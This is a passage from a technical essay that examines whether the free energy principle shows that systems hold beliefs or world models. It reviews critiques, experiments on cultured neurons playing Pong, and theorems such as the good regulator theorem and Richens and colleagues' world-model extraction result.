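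A row of four beads shows the second point. Suppose the beads are, in order, outside, sensory, active and inside, and the belief is always that the outside bead is near 100. The divergence of this belief from the correct one depends only on the sensory bead, so its slopes with respect to the active and inside beads are zero. Those are the slopes the lemma concerns, so the constant belief satisfies it perfectly, even though the outside bead actually stays near zero.

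Friston and colleagues call the unlimited divergence "unremarkable" and say it marks the difference between exact and approximate inference. This answer is weak because an approximation with no limit on its error doesn't exclude any belief.

#### The average inside and the actual inside

Newer versions of the theory avoid these counterexamples by attaching the belief to the most likely inside state for each blanket value, instead of to the actual state. Biehl and colleagues accept that this is a different proposal, but object that the most likely inside state is calculated from the blanket alone, so it is unclear why we should say that the inside holds the belief.

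The three beads show how much this matters. The correct belief about the outside is centred on $b/2$. The table gives the average divergence from it when an observer centres the belief elsewhere and keeps the variance at 1/2:

| Centre of the belief about the outside | Average divergence (nats) |
|---|---|
| Average inside position for this blanket value | 0 |
| Actual inside position | 0.50 |
| One third of the actual inside position | 0.17 |
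| Always zero, ignoring all the beads | 0.25 |

The average internal position gives a perfect belief, but an observer has to calculate it from the blanket. The actual position, converted into a belief using the theory's map, is less accurate than a constant guess. Dividing the actual position by three gives a more accurate belief, but only an observer who knows the statistics of the whole chain can choose that number.

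The problem shrinks in large systems. If a hundred inside beads hung separately from the same blanket bead, their mean position would miss by only 0.005 nats. A large population of neurons might work this way, but an inspector would have to check that a particular network does.

### How many systems meet the conditions

Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, studied how often the conditions hold in the simplest systems that could meet them, which are linear, noisy and weakly coupled. These systems had both a Markov blanket and the required limits on solenoidal flow only in a very narrow range of parameters. Systems in that range had an unusual symmetry between perception and action. Living things typically lack this symmetry, because their surroundings affect them differently from how they affect their surroundings. The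 researchers expect nonlinear systems to meet the conditions no more often.

Their second objection applies even where the conditions hold. For a given blanket value, the average motion of the inside can differ from the motion of the average inside state, but the theory treats them as the same. Suppose the blanket bead is at 2, so that the outside and inside beads both average 1. The springs on the inside bead then balance on average, so its average motion is zero. But the blanket bead has an average pull of −2, which moves it back toward the middle at an average rate of 2. The average inside position for a given blanket position is half that position, so it falls at a rate of 1. The inside bead lags behind this average because it depends on where the blanket has been, and the average motion leaves that history out.

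Aguilera and colleagues compare this to saying that organisms maximise fitness on average. That may be true of a population, but it is very little help in predicting what a particular animal will do next.

The paper drew several replies. Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, welcomed the critique and discussed an ambiguity it had found in the equations for the most likely state, but argued that it misinterprets the slopes and minima of surprise and free energy. *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle* (2022) argues that a system can have solenoidal coupling and still count as a system, so the rarity of systems without such coupling doesn't mean the principle rarely applies.

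Even if the second reply succeeds, the principle may be of limited use to an inspector. If the conditions are strict, few systems meet them, and the inspector can't use the principle to learn about the rest. Looser conditions would cover more systems, but knowing that a system meets them would reveal less about it.

### Whose model it is

Some philosophers object to the interpretation in step 4 even where the mathematics is sound. Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues distinguish two uses of Markov blankets. A scientist can use one as a statistical tool to decide which variables to ignore in a model, or claim that it is a real boundary between an organism and the world. The first use doesn't justify the second. Thomas van Es similarly argues that when a scientist describes an organism with a generative model, this doesn't show that the organism uses one. In the bead example, the precision matrix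 is part of the scientist's description of beads that have only springs.

Friston, in *The Physics of ‘As If’*, answers that the literature has always used phrases such as "as if" and "appears to". He uses "model" to mean only a generative model, and "as if" to refer to a mathematical equivalence. He compares this to treating the moon as a sphere. That description is exact at the scale an astronomer uses to predict the moon's path, but someone landing there would need to know about the craters.

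The comparison is fair, but it shows the limit of the answer. An auditor who wants to know which stored number led a robot to open a door is in the same position as the person landing on the moon.

Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston (2022), in *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy*, reply to the charge that the theory confuses a map with the territory. They separate two things that both go by the name of model:

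- The *generative model* is the joint distribution over outside, blanket and inside. It belongs to the scientist, and "need not be encoded directly in the particle or agent".
- The *recognition model* is the distribution over the outside that the scientist reads from the inside state.

On this account, the theory is a map of something that itself behaves like a map, so it doesn't confuse the theory with the thing it describes. They add that they need not assume a system literally performs inference, although they cite other authors who defend that stronger claim.

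This answers the charge of confusion, but it concedes that the principle doesn't place a generative model inside anything. An inspector most wants to know whether a system contains such a model, as an active inference agent does in its tables. Very little is also required to have a recognition model. Ramstead and colleagues accept that the relation is symmetrical, so the environment models the organism just as the organism models the environment. In the row of beads, the outside bead tracks the inside one equally well. If tracking were enough for having a model, a room would have a model of its thermostat.

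They also offer a more ambitious argument based on maximum entropy, the rule that we should choose the most spread-out distribution consistent with what we know, to avoid assuming more than the evidence supports. They argue that modelling by free energy is mathematically equivalent to applying this rule, seen from the system's side of the blanket instead of the observer's. They conclude that a free-energy model is the best possible model of a system, given what the observer knows.

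The argument relies on the assumption that systems model their environments, and do so optimally under their constraints, so it can't be evidence that a particular system has a model. The conclusion also concerns the quality of the observer's description, and an observer could describe a spring perfectly without the spring having a model inside it.

### The thermostat and the weather computer

In *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle* (2023), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes objects that the principle is an unfalsifiable tautology with no specific content. Ramstead and colleagues largely agree, saying that it has no empirical content.

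A tautology can still be useful. Byrnes cites Noether's theorem, which links each symmetry in the laws of physics to a conserved quantity. It is also a mathematical truth, but physicists who try to avoid it end up proving it again. But he says he has never seen a claim about how the brain works that was easier to explain with the free-energy principle than without it.

To test a claim that the principle implies organisms do X, he also suggests looking for a very simple thing that holds itself together but doesn't do X. The beads, for example, satisfy the four steps but don't plan, learn or store a forecast, so none of those abilities follows from the principle.

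Byrnes's main example is a thermostat. In active inference terms, a thermostat "predicts" that the room will stay at one temperature, and the heater makes the prediction come true. Byrnes asks what would happen if the thermostat's spring were sticky, or if two thermostats had to agree before the heater came on. Anyone who thinks of the device as a feedback loop can answer quickly, but he bets that people who think of it as making predictions would find the questions very hard.

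He contrasts the thermostat with a weather-forecasting supercomputer. The computer produces a signal that is optimised to match a later one. The thermostat has no such signal, so its prediction is only implicit. Much of the dispute about transparency depends on this difference. The maze agent predicts explicitly, because it calculates a probability for each cue reading before the reading arrives, and an inspector can compare these probabilities with the actual reading. The principle applies to both the thermostat and the maze agent, so it can't be used to distinguish them.

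Leventov (2023), in *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle*, answers point by point. Three of his replies matter here.

The free energy principle is meant to be general. Nobody knows what design the most capable AI systems will have, so safety researchers need terms that apply to all of them. Feedback control works well for devices that engineers designed, but less well for brains and neural networks that developed through learning. One defender of the principle also cites an experiment in which researchers used ideas from active inference to train cultured neurons. These are reasonable arguments for using the principle as a vocabulary, but an inspector can't use a vocabulary that fits every design to determine which design a system has.

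Byrnes defines explicit prediction as one signal matching a later one, and an engineer could look for such a signal. Leventov's criticism that Byrnes neither defines explicit and implicit prediction nor argues that the distinction matters therefore seems too harsh.

Recent versions of the free energy principle improve on early ones, which needed a steady state that a growing animal or a learning agent doesn't have. *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things*, for example, describes whole paths through time instead of single states. Surprise then measures how far a path departs from the expected one. Ramstead and colleagues treat the older version as the long-run limit of the newer.

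Using paths removes one restrictive assumption, but it does no more to show that a system contains a model. The two end beads sit symmetrically about the blanket bead, so their average paths are also the same for any path the blanket bead takes. Leventov also points out that in the path-based version, the inside's path represents the outside's path over the same period, not the future. He concludes that the principle alone is not a theory of agency. Active inference adds beliefs about the future and a rule for choosing between actions, and he regards it as inspired by the principle, not derived from it.

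### A stricter test of what counts as a belief

Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, set a stricter condition than tracking, allowing an observer to interpret a system's states as beliefs only if those beliefs change as Bayes' rule requires.

They start with a machine, which has a set of states, a set of inputs and a rule (possibly random) for moving to the next state. An interpretation adds a belief $\psi(h|y)$ over hypotheses $h$ for each state $y$, and a model $\phi(s|h)$ of how probable each input $s$ is under each hypothesis. In the simplest case the true hypothesis never changes. The interpretation is consistent if, whenever the machine can go from state $y$ to state $y'$ on input $s$,

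$$\psi(h|y)\,\phi(s|h) = \psi_S(s|y)\,\psi(h|y')$$

where $\psi_S(s|y)$ is the total probability of the input under the belief held in state $y$. In words, the belief attached to the new state must be the posterior that follows from the old belief and the input.

The test doesn't refer to the outside world, so a machine can be consistent and still completely wrong, as the maze agent is when its cue breaks. Virgo and colleagues regard this as an advantage over the free-energy principle, which derives a system's beliefs from the true statistics of its environment and so has trouble describing mistaken beliefs.

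#### Two readings of one tally

One of Virgo and colleagues' examples is a machine that keeps two counts, as the maze agent does with its tally of right and wrong cue readings, which went from 9 and 1 to 44 and 36 after the cue broke. Such a machine has at least two consistent interpretations. In the first, the cue's reliability could be any number from 0 to 1. In the second, the cue is right either 75% or 25% of the time, and the machine is inferring which. Under the second interpretation, the 75% hypothesis has probability $3^k/(1+3^k)$, where $k$ is the number of right readings minus the number of wrong ones.

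| Interpretation | Chance that the next reading is right, at 9 and 1 | The same, at 44 and 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability could be anything from 0 to 1 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| Reliability is either 0.75 or 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Both interpretations obey Bayes' rule exactly. Under the first, the agent has nearly stopped trusting the cue. Under the second, it is still more than 99.9% sure that the cue is the good kind, because the difference between the counts is 8 in both cases. An observer can also replace 0.75 and 0.25 with 0.6 and 0.4, or any other pair that adds up to 1, so there are infinitely many consistent interpretations.

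The test does exclude some interpretations. A machine that stores only the difference between the counts can't be estimating a reliability between 0 and 1. Its state is the same before and after 70 evenly divided readings, but Bayes' rule would require its estimate to change.

Virgo and colleagues conclude that nobody can choose between consistent interpretations by looking only at a machine's internal dynamics. They leave open the possibility that the wider context, such as the designer's intentions, could provide grounds for choosing. For the maze agent, the rest of the program provides those grounds. When it scores the arms, it divides the number of correct readings by the total and uses the result as the cue's reliability, which fits the first interpretation and not the second. Their framework leaves out this kind of evidence because it covers inference without action.

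#### Springs under the stricter test

At the other extreme, some machines have only trivial interpretations, which assign the same belief to every state. Virgo and colleagues prove that this holds for any finite machine that can move from any state to any other in one step, whatever the input. The inside bead is such a machine if we round its position to a finite grid and the noise can carry it to any grid point in one step. It then fails the stricter test, although it passed all four steps of the free-energy argument.

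Without the noise, the bead passes the test. Every 0.1 time units, its new position is roughly 0.8 times its old position plus 0.1 times the blanket's. A Kalman filter, a standard Bayesian method for tracking a changing quantity from noisy readings, makes the same update if it assumes the quantity keeps 90% of its value at each step and gives each new reading a weight of one ninth. The filter's belief can have any variance, as long as the assumed noise scales with it, so infinitely many interpretations are again consistent with the bead's motion.

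It is odd that a little noise leaves no interesting interpretations where there were infinitely many. A real computer with a tiny chance of jumping from any state to any other would also fail the exact test, so that test is too strict for physical devices. A practical test would have to allow approximate updates. Virgo and colleagues think the free-energy principle might supply a consistency rule that allows them, but they did not know whether anyone could write it down.

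### What an auditor may infer from the principle alone

An auditor who knows only that the free-energy principle applies to a warehouse robot can infer that the robot's inside and outside are statistically independent given its blanket, and that an informed observer could learn something about the average state of the warehouse from the robot's average internal state. The auditor can also infer that someone could write down a free energy that the robot appears, at least on average, to reduce.

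The auditor can't infer from the free energy principle that the robot stores a model, or that any number it stores is a belief that affects its actions. Nor can the auditor infer what the robot prefers or what it will do next. Evidence for any of these has to come from the robot's program, its log or experiments on its internal states. Some theorems do derive a model from an agent's competence at a range of tasks, but competence is a much stronger assumption than persistence.

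Even the blanket is hard to use as a check. An auditor could look for a hidden sensor by testing whether the robot's internal states still correlate with the warehouse after accounting for the known sensors and motors. But this test would give a false alarm on Biehl and colleagues' first counterexample, where a correlation of 0.15 remains even though there is no hidden channel.

The two camps disagree much less about agents built to minimise free energy. Biehl and colleagues say their objections don't affect work that assumes a free-energy-minimising agent from the start. Friston and colleagues describe the principle by itself as "just a theoretical exercise", which becomes more interesting when someone writes down a generative model and builds a system from it. If the robot was built this way, the auditor can look for the model in its code.

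## Evidence from living neurons

A dish of living neurons has no code to read, so researchers who think it holds a model have to infer that model from the neurons' activity. In *Experimental validation of the free-energy principle with in vitro neural networks*, Isomura, Kotani and colleagues (2023) write that the principle can arguably describe any biological data, so mapping neurons to beliefs isn't enough to validate it. As a harder test, they tried to forecast a network's later responses from its early ones.

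### Two hidden sources and a dish of rat neurons

The team, which included Friston, grew cortical cells from rat embryos on dishes with 64 electrodes and sent pulses through 32 of them. Every second, each of two hidden sources was on or off at random. Sixteen electrodes copied source 1 with probability 75% and source 2 with probability 25%, and the other sixteen did the reverse. The neurons received only the mixed pulses, and the task was to tell the two sources apart.

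Each session had 256 seconds of pulses and 244 seconds of rest. The same sequence ran in all 100 sessions, which took about 14 hours. The main condition comprised 30 experiments on 21 cultures. Only seven of the experiments were new, and the rest reused recordings made for *Cultured Cortical Neurons Can Perform Blind Source Separation* (2015).

Over the sessions, many neurons came to respond strongly when one source was on and weakly when it was off. In an average experiment, 17 electrodes recorded stronger responses to source 1, 15 recorded stronger responses to source 2 and about 12 showed no preference. A drug that blocks NMDA receptors, which many forms of synaptic plasticity need, partly prevented the change. The neurons were therefore learning, and the 2015 paper attributes this to a modified form of Hebbian plasticity, the strengthening of connections between cells that are active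 together.

This rival explanation is hard to separate from free-energy minimisation because one can be mathematically converted into the other.

### How a neuron's equation becomes Bayes' rule

Isomura, Shimazaki and Friston (2022), in *Canonical neural networks perform active inference*, study networks of simplified neurons. In the simplest case, a neuron's activity $x$ settles at

$$x = \mathrm{sig}(Wo + h), \qquad \mathrm{sig}(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

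where $o$ is the input, $W$ is the strength of the connections and $h$ sets how readily the neuron fires. Bayes' rule for a yes-or-no question has the same form. The log odds after an observation equal the evidence from that observation plus the prior log odds, and the function $\mathrm{sig}$ turns log odds back into a probability.

The maze agent's cue shows the match. Let the input be 1 when the cue reads "left" and 0 when it reads "right", and give a neuron a connection strength of 4.39:

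| Excitability $h$ | Activity after "left" | Activity after "right" |
|---|---|---|
| −2.20 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| −0.81 | 0.97 | 0.31 |

The first row shows the maze agent's beliefs that the food is on the left. The second shows the beliefs of an agent that gets the same cue but starts out 80% sure the food is on the left. In this translation, making the neuron more excitable is the same as raising its prior.

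But the second row has other translations, such as an agent with an even prior whose cue reads "left" 56% of the time when the food is on the left and 1.6% of the time when it is on the right. One neuron's responses aren't enough to determine which part of $h$ is prior and which is likelihood.

Isomura and colleagues settle this by adding a learning rule. Their derivation has four steps:

1. They integrate the equation for neural activity to obtain a cost function, $L$, that the activity lowers.
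2. They assume that changes in the connections lower the same $L$.
3. Differentiating $L$ then gives the learning rule. It has a Hebbian part and a homeostatic part that depends on how active the neuron is.
4. They match $L$ term by term with the variational free energy $F$ of a particular POMDP. The two agree, apart from terms that become negligible after many observations.

Activity then corresponds to beliefs about hidden states, connection strengths to the learned A table, and the rest of the excitability to the prior. The derivation identifies a specific Bayesian description without relying on the complete class theorem, which guarantees only that some such description exists.

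This equivalence holds for a class of equations, and it limits what a good fit can show. Since $L$ and $F$ are the same function in two notations, any recording that fits one fits the other equally well. A neuroscientist could make identical predictions from the same neuron model, with its Hebbian and homeostatic learning rule, without using the concept of free energy.

A poor fit would not necessarily count against the Bayesian reading either. Isomura and colleagues say that real neurons with a different activation function would correspond to a different generative model. A plain Hebbian network that fails to separate the sources counts as a Bayesian learner with biased priors. Experiments can refute a particular set of equations, but another set with its own Bayesian interpretation can replace it.

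### Forecasting ninety sessions from the first ten

The culture experiment tested one such set. Isomura and colleagues used recordings from sessions 1–10 to estimate the excitability of two groups of neurons (one for each source) and the strength of their connections to the 32 inputs. They then ran the equations forward through sessions 11–100, feeding in the known pulses but no further recordings.

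They report an error of less than 4% in the forecast connection strengths up to the last session, and that they could predict more than 80% of the responses in session 100. They also ran four experiments in which the pulses left the two sources unmixed and four in which the pulses mixed them half and half. Free energy fell faster when the sources were unmixed, as the equations imply.

*Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction*, a 2025 review, calls this result the most direct evidence yet that neuronal cultures perform variational Bayesian inference. The result supports the shared equations, because the neurons could have learned more slowly or not at all. But the forecast was easier to get right than it sounds, for three reasons.

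Nobody measured a connection. The "observed" strengths come from the recorded responses through the formula

$$\mathrm{sig}(W_1) = \frac{\langle x\,o\rangle}{\langle x\rangle}$$

where $W_1$ is the excitatory part of the connection and the brackets are averages over time. This is the share of a neuron's activity that coincided with a given input. The forecast strengths come from the same formula and the same pulses, with predicted responses in place of recorded ones. Two sets of numbers built this way will resemble each other even if the predicted responses are mediocre.

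How much they resemble each other depends on how selective the neurons became. Suppose a forecaster simply assumes that no neuron will ever prefer a source. Under the paper's measure of error, that forecaster would get these results if the neurons responded only to their own source:

| Average response with the source on / off (scale 0 to 1) | Error of forecasting no preference |
|---|---|
| 0.6 / 0.4 | 1.2% |
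| 0.7 / 0.3 | 4.8% |
| 0.8 / 0.2 | 10.1% |
| 1 / 0 | 23.8% |

An error of 4% is therefore impressive for strongly selective neurons and worse than useless for weakly selective ones. The main text doesn't compare the forecast with a simple one like this, or with the assumption that session 100 will look like session 10. The second comparison matters because every session used the same sequence of pulses.

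The third reason is that the researchers used later data to help define what they were forecasting. They assigned an electrode to a source if its average response over all 100 sessions differed by more than half a spike between the two sources. So the forecast concerned neurons already known to prefer that source over the whole experiment. The test would be much stricter if they assigned electrodes using only the first ten sessions and then switched to a new sequence of pulses.

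Even a perfect score on the stricter test would not rule out the Hebbian account, because both accounts predict the same result. Telling them apart requires a prediction that follows from only one of them. For example, researchers could use the Bayesian account to derive the learning rule from the task alone, before recording from the neurons. If cultures facing a different kind of hidden source then followed the best rule for that source, a fixed Hebbian rule could not explain it.

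### Drugs as changes of prior belief

The most distinctive prediction concerned excitability. If it encodes the prior, a drug that makes neurons fire more readily should act like a prior belief that the sources are usually on. Isomura and colleagues gave some cultures bicuculline, which blocks an inhibitory receptor, and others diazepam, which strengthens inhibition. They compared these with simulated networks whose priors were too high or too low:

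| Condition | Experiments | Spikes per pulse pattern (new recordings) | Simulated prior that a source is on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 30 | 3.0 | 0.5 (correct) |
| Bicuculline | 6 | 3.7 | 0.8 |
| Diazepam | 7 | 2.3 | 0.2 |

Both drugs made the neurons significantly less selective, and both wrong priors did the same in the simulation. The drugs hadn't simply switched off plasticity, because the connections still became more specific to one source, though significantly less than in the controls.

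This result also has a plain explanation. A neuron that fires on almost every trial fires alongside every mixture of inputs, so a Hebbian rule does not favour one source. A neuron that almost never fires coincides with its inputs too rarely to learn from them. The word "prior" adds little here, because the researchers estimate the prior from the neurons' average activity, so a drug that raises activity raises the estimate more or less by definition.

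A more informative experiment would change the sources to suit the drug. If bicuculline has shifted the prior to about 0.8, cultures on bicuculline should learn well again when each source is on 80% of the time, while cultures on diazepam should get worse. If the drugs disrupt learning in some more general way, changing the sources shouldn't restore it. A recovery would be good evidence that the drugs act through excitability, although the Hebbian equations also predict a recovery.

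### Neurons that play Pong

The rat neurons received signals but couldn't affect them. *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* (Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues, 2022) describes DishBrain, a system in which cultures also acted. Mouse or human cortical cells on a chip controlled the paddle in a simplified version of the video game Pong. Eight electrodes signalled the ball's position to the cells through the location and rate of the pulses. More activity in one set of regions moved the paddle up, and more in another moved it down.

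When the paddle hit the ball, all eight electrodes delivered regular pulses at 100 a second for a tenth of a second. When it missed, the cells received pulses at random places and times for four seconds, and after a four-second pause the ball restarted in a random direction. Kagan and colleagues reasoned that cells that minimise free energy should come to avoid the unpredictable input, and that they could do so only by hitting the ball.

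The main experiment compared the first five minutes of play with the next fifteen. Its 399 sessions included three kinds of control: chips with liquid but no cells, cultures that moved the paddle without receiving any signals, and a simulation in which random noise moved it. Only the cultures with feedback had significantly longer rallies in the later period, and by then they outperformed all three controls.

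| Cells | Sessions | Cultures | $t$ statistic for the improvement | Improvement in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 101 | 9 | 6.15 | About 0.6 |
| Human | 138 | 11 | 10.44 | About 0.9 |

The last column converts the $t$ statistics on the assumption that each session contributes one independent before-and-after pair. Sessions from the same culture aren't independent, so the evidence is weaker than the tiny p-values suggest. The human cells also started worse than the chips without cells, which accounts for part of their larger improvement. The learning didn't clearly last, since cultures seemed to relearn the game in each session.

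#### Predictability or the stimulation itself

A second experiment, with 486 sessions, varied the feedback:

| Condition | After a hit | After a miss | Rally length over the session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stimulus | Regular burst | Random pulses, then a restart | Increased |
| Silent | Nothing extra | Silence, then a restart | No significant increase |
| No feedback | Nothing extra | The ball bounces and play continues | No significant increase |

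In the later period, cultures in the silent condition still did better than those without feedback. This fits the idea that unpredictability matters, since the ball restarts in a random direction even when a miss brings only silence. It also shows that information about the ball isn't enough, because the cultures without feedback received it too.

But the two kinds of feedback differed in more than predictability. The pulses after a miss had twice the voltage of those after a hit (150 against 75 millivolts) and lasted forty times as long. Kagan and colleagues themselves suggest a mechanism that doesn't require beliefs, in which regular bursts might stabilise the connections that produced a hit, while random pulses might disrupt those that produced a miss. The feedback would then change the network directly, much as reward and punishment would.

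Kagan and colleagues' measurements of neural activity don't settle the matter. They used the entropy of the responses as a stand-in for surprise, and it rose after random pulses, as they had predicted, but it rose even more after silence. If the cells learn by avoiding states of high entropy, they should have learned at least as well from silence as from random pulses, but they learned less. Kagan and colleagues reply that entropy inside the culture need not match unpredictability outside it. That may be right, but it also means that their measure of surprise can't explain which feedback worked. They call the results supportive but not conclusive and say that future work should include a generative model, which they didn't fit in this experiment.

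A small change to the feedback could separate the two explanations. Some cultures could receive the same irregular series of pulses after every miss. Others would receive a new irregular series each time, with the same voltage, duration and number of pulses. If the cells avoid unpredictability, the repeated series should lose its effect once they have learned it. If the pulses work by disrupting connections, both kinds of feedback should keep working. The researchers could also play one culture's feedback to another culture, whose own hits and misses would not affect the feedback. Any improvement in the second culture would have to come from the stimulation alone.

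#### The dispute over sentience

The published criticism focused on the paper's language. Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues wrote in *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (2023) that the original paper had drawn favourable media coverage and a widespread negative reaction from scientists. One expert described the results as "simple (albeit interesting and scientifically important) circuit responses" in a comment published by the Science Media Centre.

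In *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience*, Kagan, Razi and colleagues (2023) replied that they had meant to deflate the word "sentience", which they had defined as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. They denied overselling the work but acknowledged that their introduction had left out earlier studies the critics named. They also proposed that papers in this field include glossaries.

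A glossary would prevent some misunderstandings, but the definition of sentience is very broad. It would include AXIOM, which responds to pixels through adaptive internal processes. The reply also contains no new data, and whether predictability drives the learning doesn't depend on terminology.

### Telling active inference from reinforcement

Even if cultures do avoid unpredictable input, a critic could treat predictability as a reward and describe the result as reinforcement learning. The 2022 equivalence makes this objection harder to answer, because its version of active inference looks a lot like reinforcement. In that work, Isomura and colleagues simulated a network that learned to cross mazes from left to right. After each stretch of movement, a signal $\Gamma$ between 0 and 1 graded the recent decisions, and the Hebbian part of the learning rule was multiplied by $1 - 2\Gamma$:

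| Recent movement | $\Gamma$ | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Far enough to the right | 0 | 1 |
| Somewhat to the right | 0.45 | 0.1 |
| Not to the right | 0.55 | −0.1 |

Good results therefore strengthen the connections behind a decision, and bad ones weaken them. Isomura and colleagues call $\Gamma$ a risk, compare it to the action of dopamine, and distinguish their scheme from standard reinforcement-learning algorithms, which learn the value of states and actions. The network learned to reach the goal, and they could use priors recovered from its activity to predict how it would learn in new mazes. Unlike the maze agent, however, the network evaluated decisions after the fact and didn't compare future actions by their expected information gain.

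*Transferring active inference to newly encountered prism-shifted environments* extends the same kind of network to simulated arm movements, where the risk is the distance from the target. This shows that the equations can handle another task, but leaves open whether living neurons choose actions to gain information.

DishBrain could be adapted to test whether neurons seek information. One pattern of activity would switch on a signal that reveals which of two hidden sources is active, and another would switch on an uninformative signal of equal strength and variability. Neither signal would change the feedback or help the culture get better feedback later. A learner that seeks only reward, or one that only avoids unpredictable input, would have no reason to prefer either signal. An active inference agent uncertain about the source should prefer the first, and should lose this preference if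 the source stops changing and the agent becomes certain which one is active. Reinforcement learners with a bonus for information would behave the same way, so a positive result would show that the neurons seek information but not that they calculate expected free energy.

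## Whether other learned agents also contain beliefs and world models

An artificial neural network is much easier to examine than a dish of neurons, because a researcher can record every number in it and rerun it with one number changed. If ordinary networks also contain beliefs, advocates of active inference overstate the contrast between their readable agents and opaque learned ones.

Whether other learned agents contain world models depends largely on what counts as a model. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers use "world model" for video generators, learned simulators and predictors of what an action will do, and that some would say any policy implicitly contains one. A policy here is a rule that picks an action from what the agent has observed, not a planned sequence of actions as in active inference. Several theorems are meant to show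 that an agent must have a model if it succeeds at its task, but they use different definitions of a model.

### The good regulator theorem

*Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) contains the oldest of these theorems. In it, a system is in some state $S$, a regulator takes an action $R$, and together these determine an outcome $Z$. The best regulator minimizes the entropy of $Z$, a measure of how much outcomes vary.

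The proof starts with a regulator that, in some state, chooses at random between two actions that lead to different outcomes. Shifting probability from one action to the other, in the right direction, makes the outcomes less varied, so this regulator isn't optimal. An optimal regulator can therefore mix only actions that lead to the same outcome, and it could use just one of them instead. The simplest optimal regulator takes one action for each state, which gives a function $h$ from $S$ to $R$. Conant and Ashby call a regulator with such a function a model of the system, and they conclude that a successful brain must form models of its environment.

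The maze shows how little this requires. Let $S$ be the location of the food, let the regulator see it, and add the option of staying at the junction, where nothing happens:

| Rule | Outcome | Entropy of the outcome | Does the action depend on the food? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter the arm with the food | Always food | 0 | Yes |
| Enter the arm with the shock | Always a shock | 0 | Yes |
| Stay at the junction | Always nothing | 0 | No |

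All three rules are optimal and count as models of the maze, including the one that ignores it. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) makes the same objection. It argues that the theorem shows only that the regulator's policy is deterministic, and a deterministic policy can assign the same action to every state.

The title is also too broad. A regulator that stays at the junction and lifts a random paw is still optimal, but its action isn't a function of the food's location. Conant and Ashby admit that such regulators are not models and call them unnecessarily complex. Wentworth (2021) wrote in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* that theirs "may be the most misleading title and summary" he had seen on a mathematics paper.

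*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) presents a version of the theorem based on beliefs. It calls an agent a good regulator if, from some starting points, the agent and its environment stay within a set of acceptable states forever. An observer can then treat each internal state of the agent as a belief about which states the environment might be in, but not how probable each one is.

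A thermostat controls the heater in a room that warms by one degree a minute when the heater is on and cools by one degree a minute when it is off. The thermostat turns the heater on at 20 degrees and off at 23. Once it has settled into this cycle, the heater is on only at 20, 21 or 22 degrees and off only at 21, 22 or 23. An observer can therefore read "on" as the belief that the room is between 20 and 22 degrees, and that belief is always true.

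This theorem applies to every good regulator, but the beliefs can be trivial. For example, a heater with no switch that happens to keep a room at 21 degrees has only one internal state, so it has only one belief, which never changes. Virgo and colleagues accept this. They regard the model as something the observer attributes to the system, though real regularities in the system make that interpretation possible. Applying the theorem to a thermostat would still not reveal the explicit temperature prediction that Byrnes looked for.

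### The internal model principle

Control engineers have a related result about controllers that cancel a disturbance. Suppose the wind pushes a platform left one second and right the next, and a motor pushes back to keep the platform still. A still platform gives the motor no information about the wind, so if the motor keeps cancelling the wind, something inside it must alternate in step with the wind.

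Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, set out four assumptions behind a standard version of the result:

1. The environment (the wind) follows its own course, whatever the platform and controller do.
2. The controller succeeds, so the whole system always reaches its target states and stays there.
3. From then on, the controller's state changes without any information from the platform.
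4. Each state of the environment then occurs with exactly one state of the whole system.

Given all four assumptions, there is a map from the environment's states to the controller's states that preserves how they change. The third assumption is strong, because a controller that faces random gusts has to keep reacting to them. Baltieri and colleagues find the fourth hard to motivate in practice. Without it, the controller still has a model, but of the whole settled system, including itself.

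They also prove that an observer can interpret any controller with such a model as a Bayesian reasoner, again using lists of possibilities. The observer can interpret one half of the motor's cycle as the belief that the wind is pushing left. This belief changes on schedule whatever the sensors register, so the reasoner never learns from evidence. The maze agent's belief, by contrast, changes only when it reads the cue or opens an arm. The principle connects two meanings of "model", but it doesn't help an inspector find beliefs that respond to evidence.

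### Extracting a world model from an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind assume that the agent is competent at many different goals, which is a much stronger assumption than successful regulation. They define a world model as an estimate of the transition probabilities $P_{ss'}(a)$, the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. An active inference agent stores such an estimate in its B table.

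Their theorem has three conditions:

- The environment has finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities. The agent can get from any state to any other, and it always observes which state it is in.
- The agent accepts goals as input and follows a deterministic policy. A goal is a sequence of up to $n$ sub-goals in a fixed order, or a choice between several such sequences.
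- For each goal, the agent's chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best chance that any agent could have.

The agent's policy then determines an estimate $\hat{P}$ of every transition probability, with an error of at most

$$\big|\hat{P}_{ss'}(a) - P_{ss'}(a)\big| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P_{ss'}(a)\big(1-P_{ss'}(a)\big)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

These are some values of the bound:

| True probability | Longest goal, $n$ | Failure rate, $\delta$ | Largest possible error |
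|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 | 0 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 51 | 0 | 0.06 |
| 0.9 | 51 | 0.5 | 0.085 |
| 0.9 | 501 | 0 | 0.019 |
| 0.001 | 51 | 0 | 0.006 |

How accurate an agent's model must be depends more on the length of its goals than on its reliability. An agent that succeeds only half as often as the best one still needs a fairly accurate model if its goals are long enough. The result is weaker for rare events. In the last row, the possible error is six times the probability itself. An agent can therefore be very competent without having learned about rare events, which may be the ones an auditor cares about most.

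#### How the extraction works

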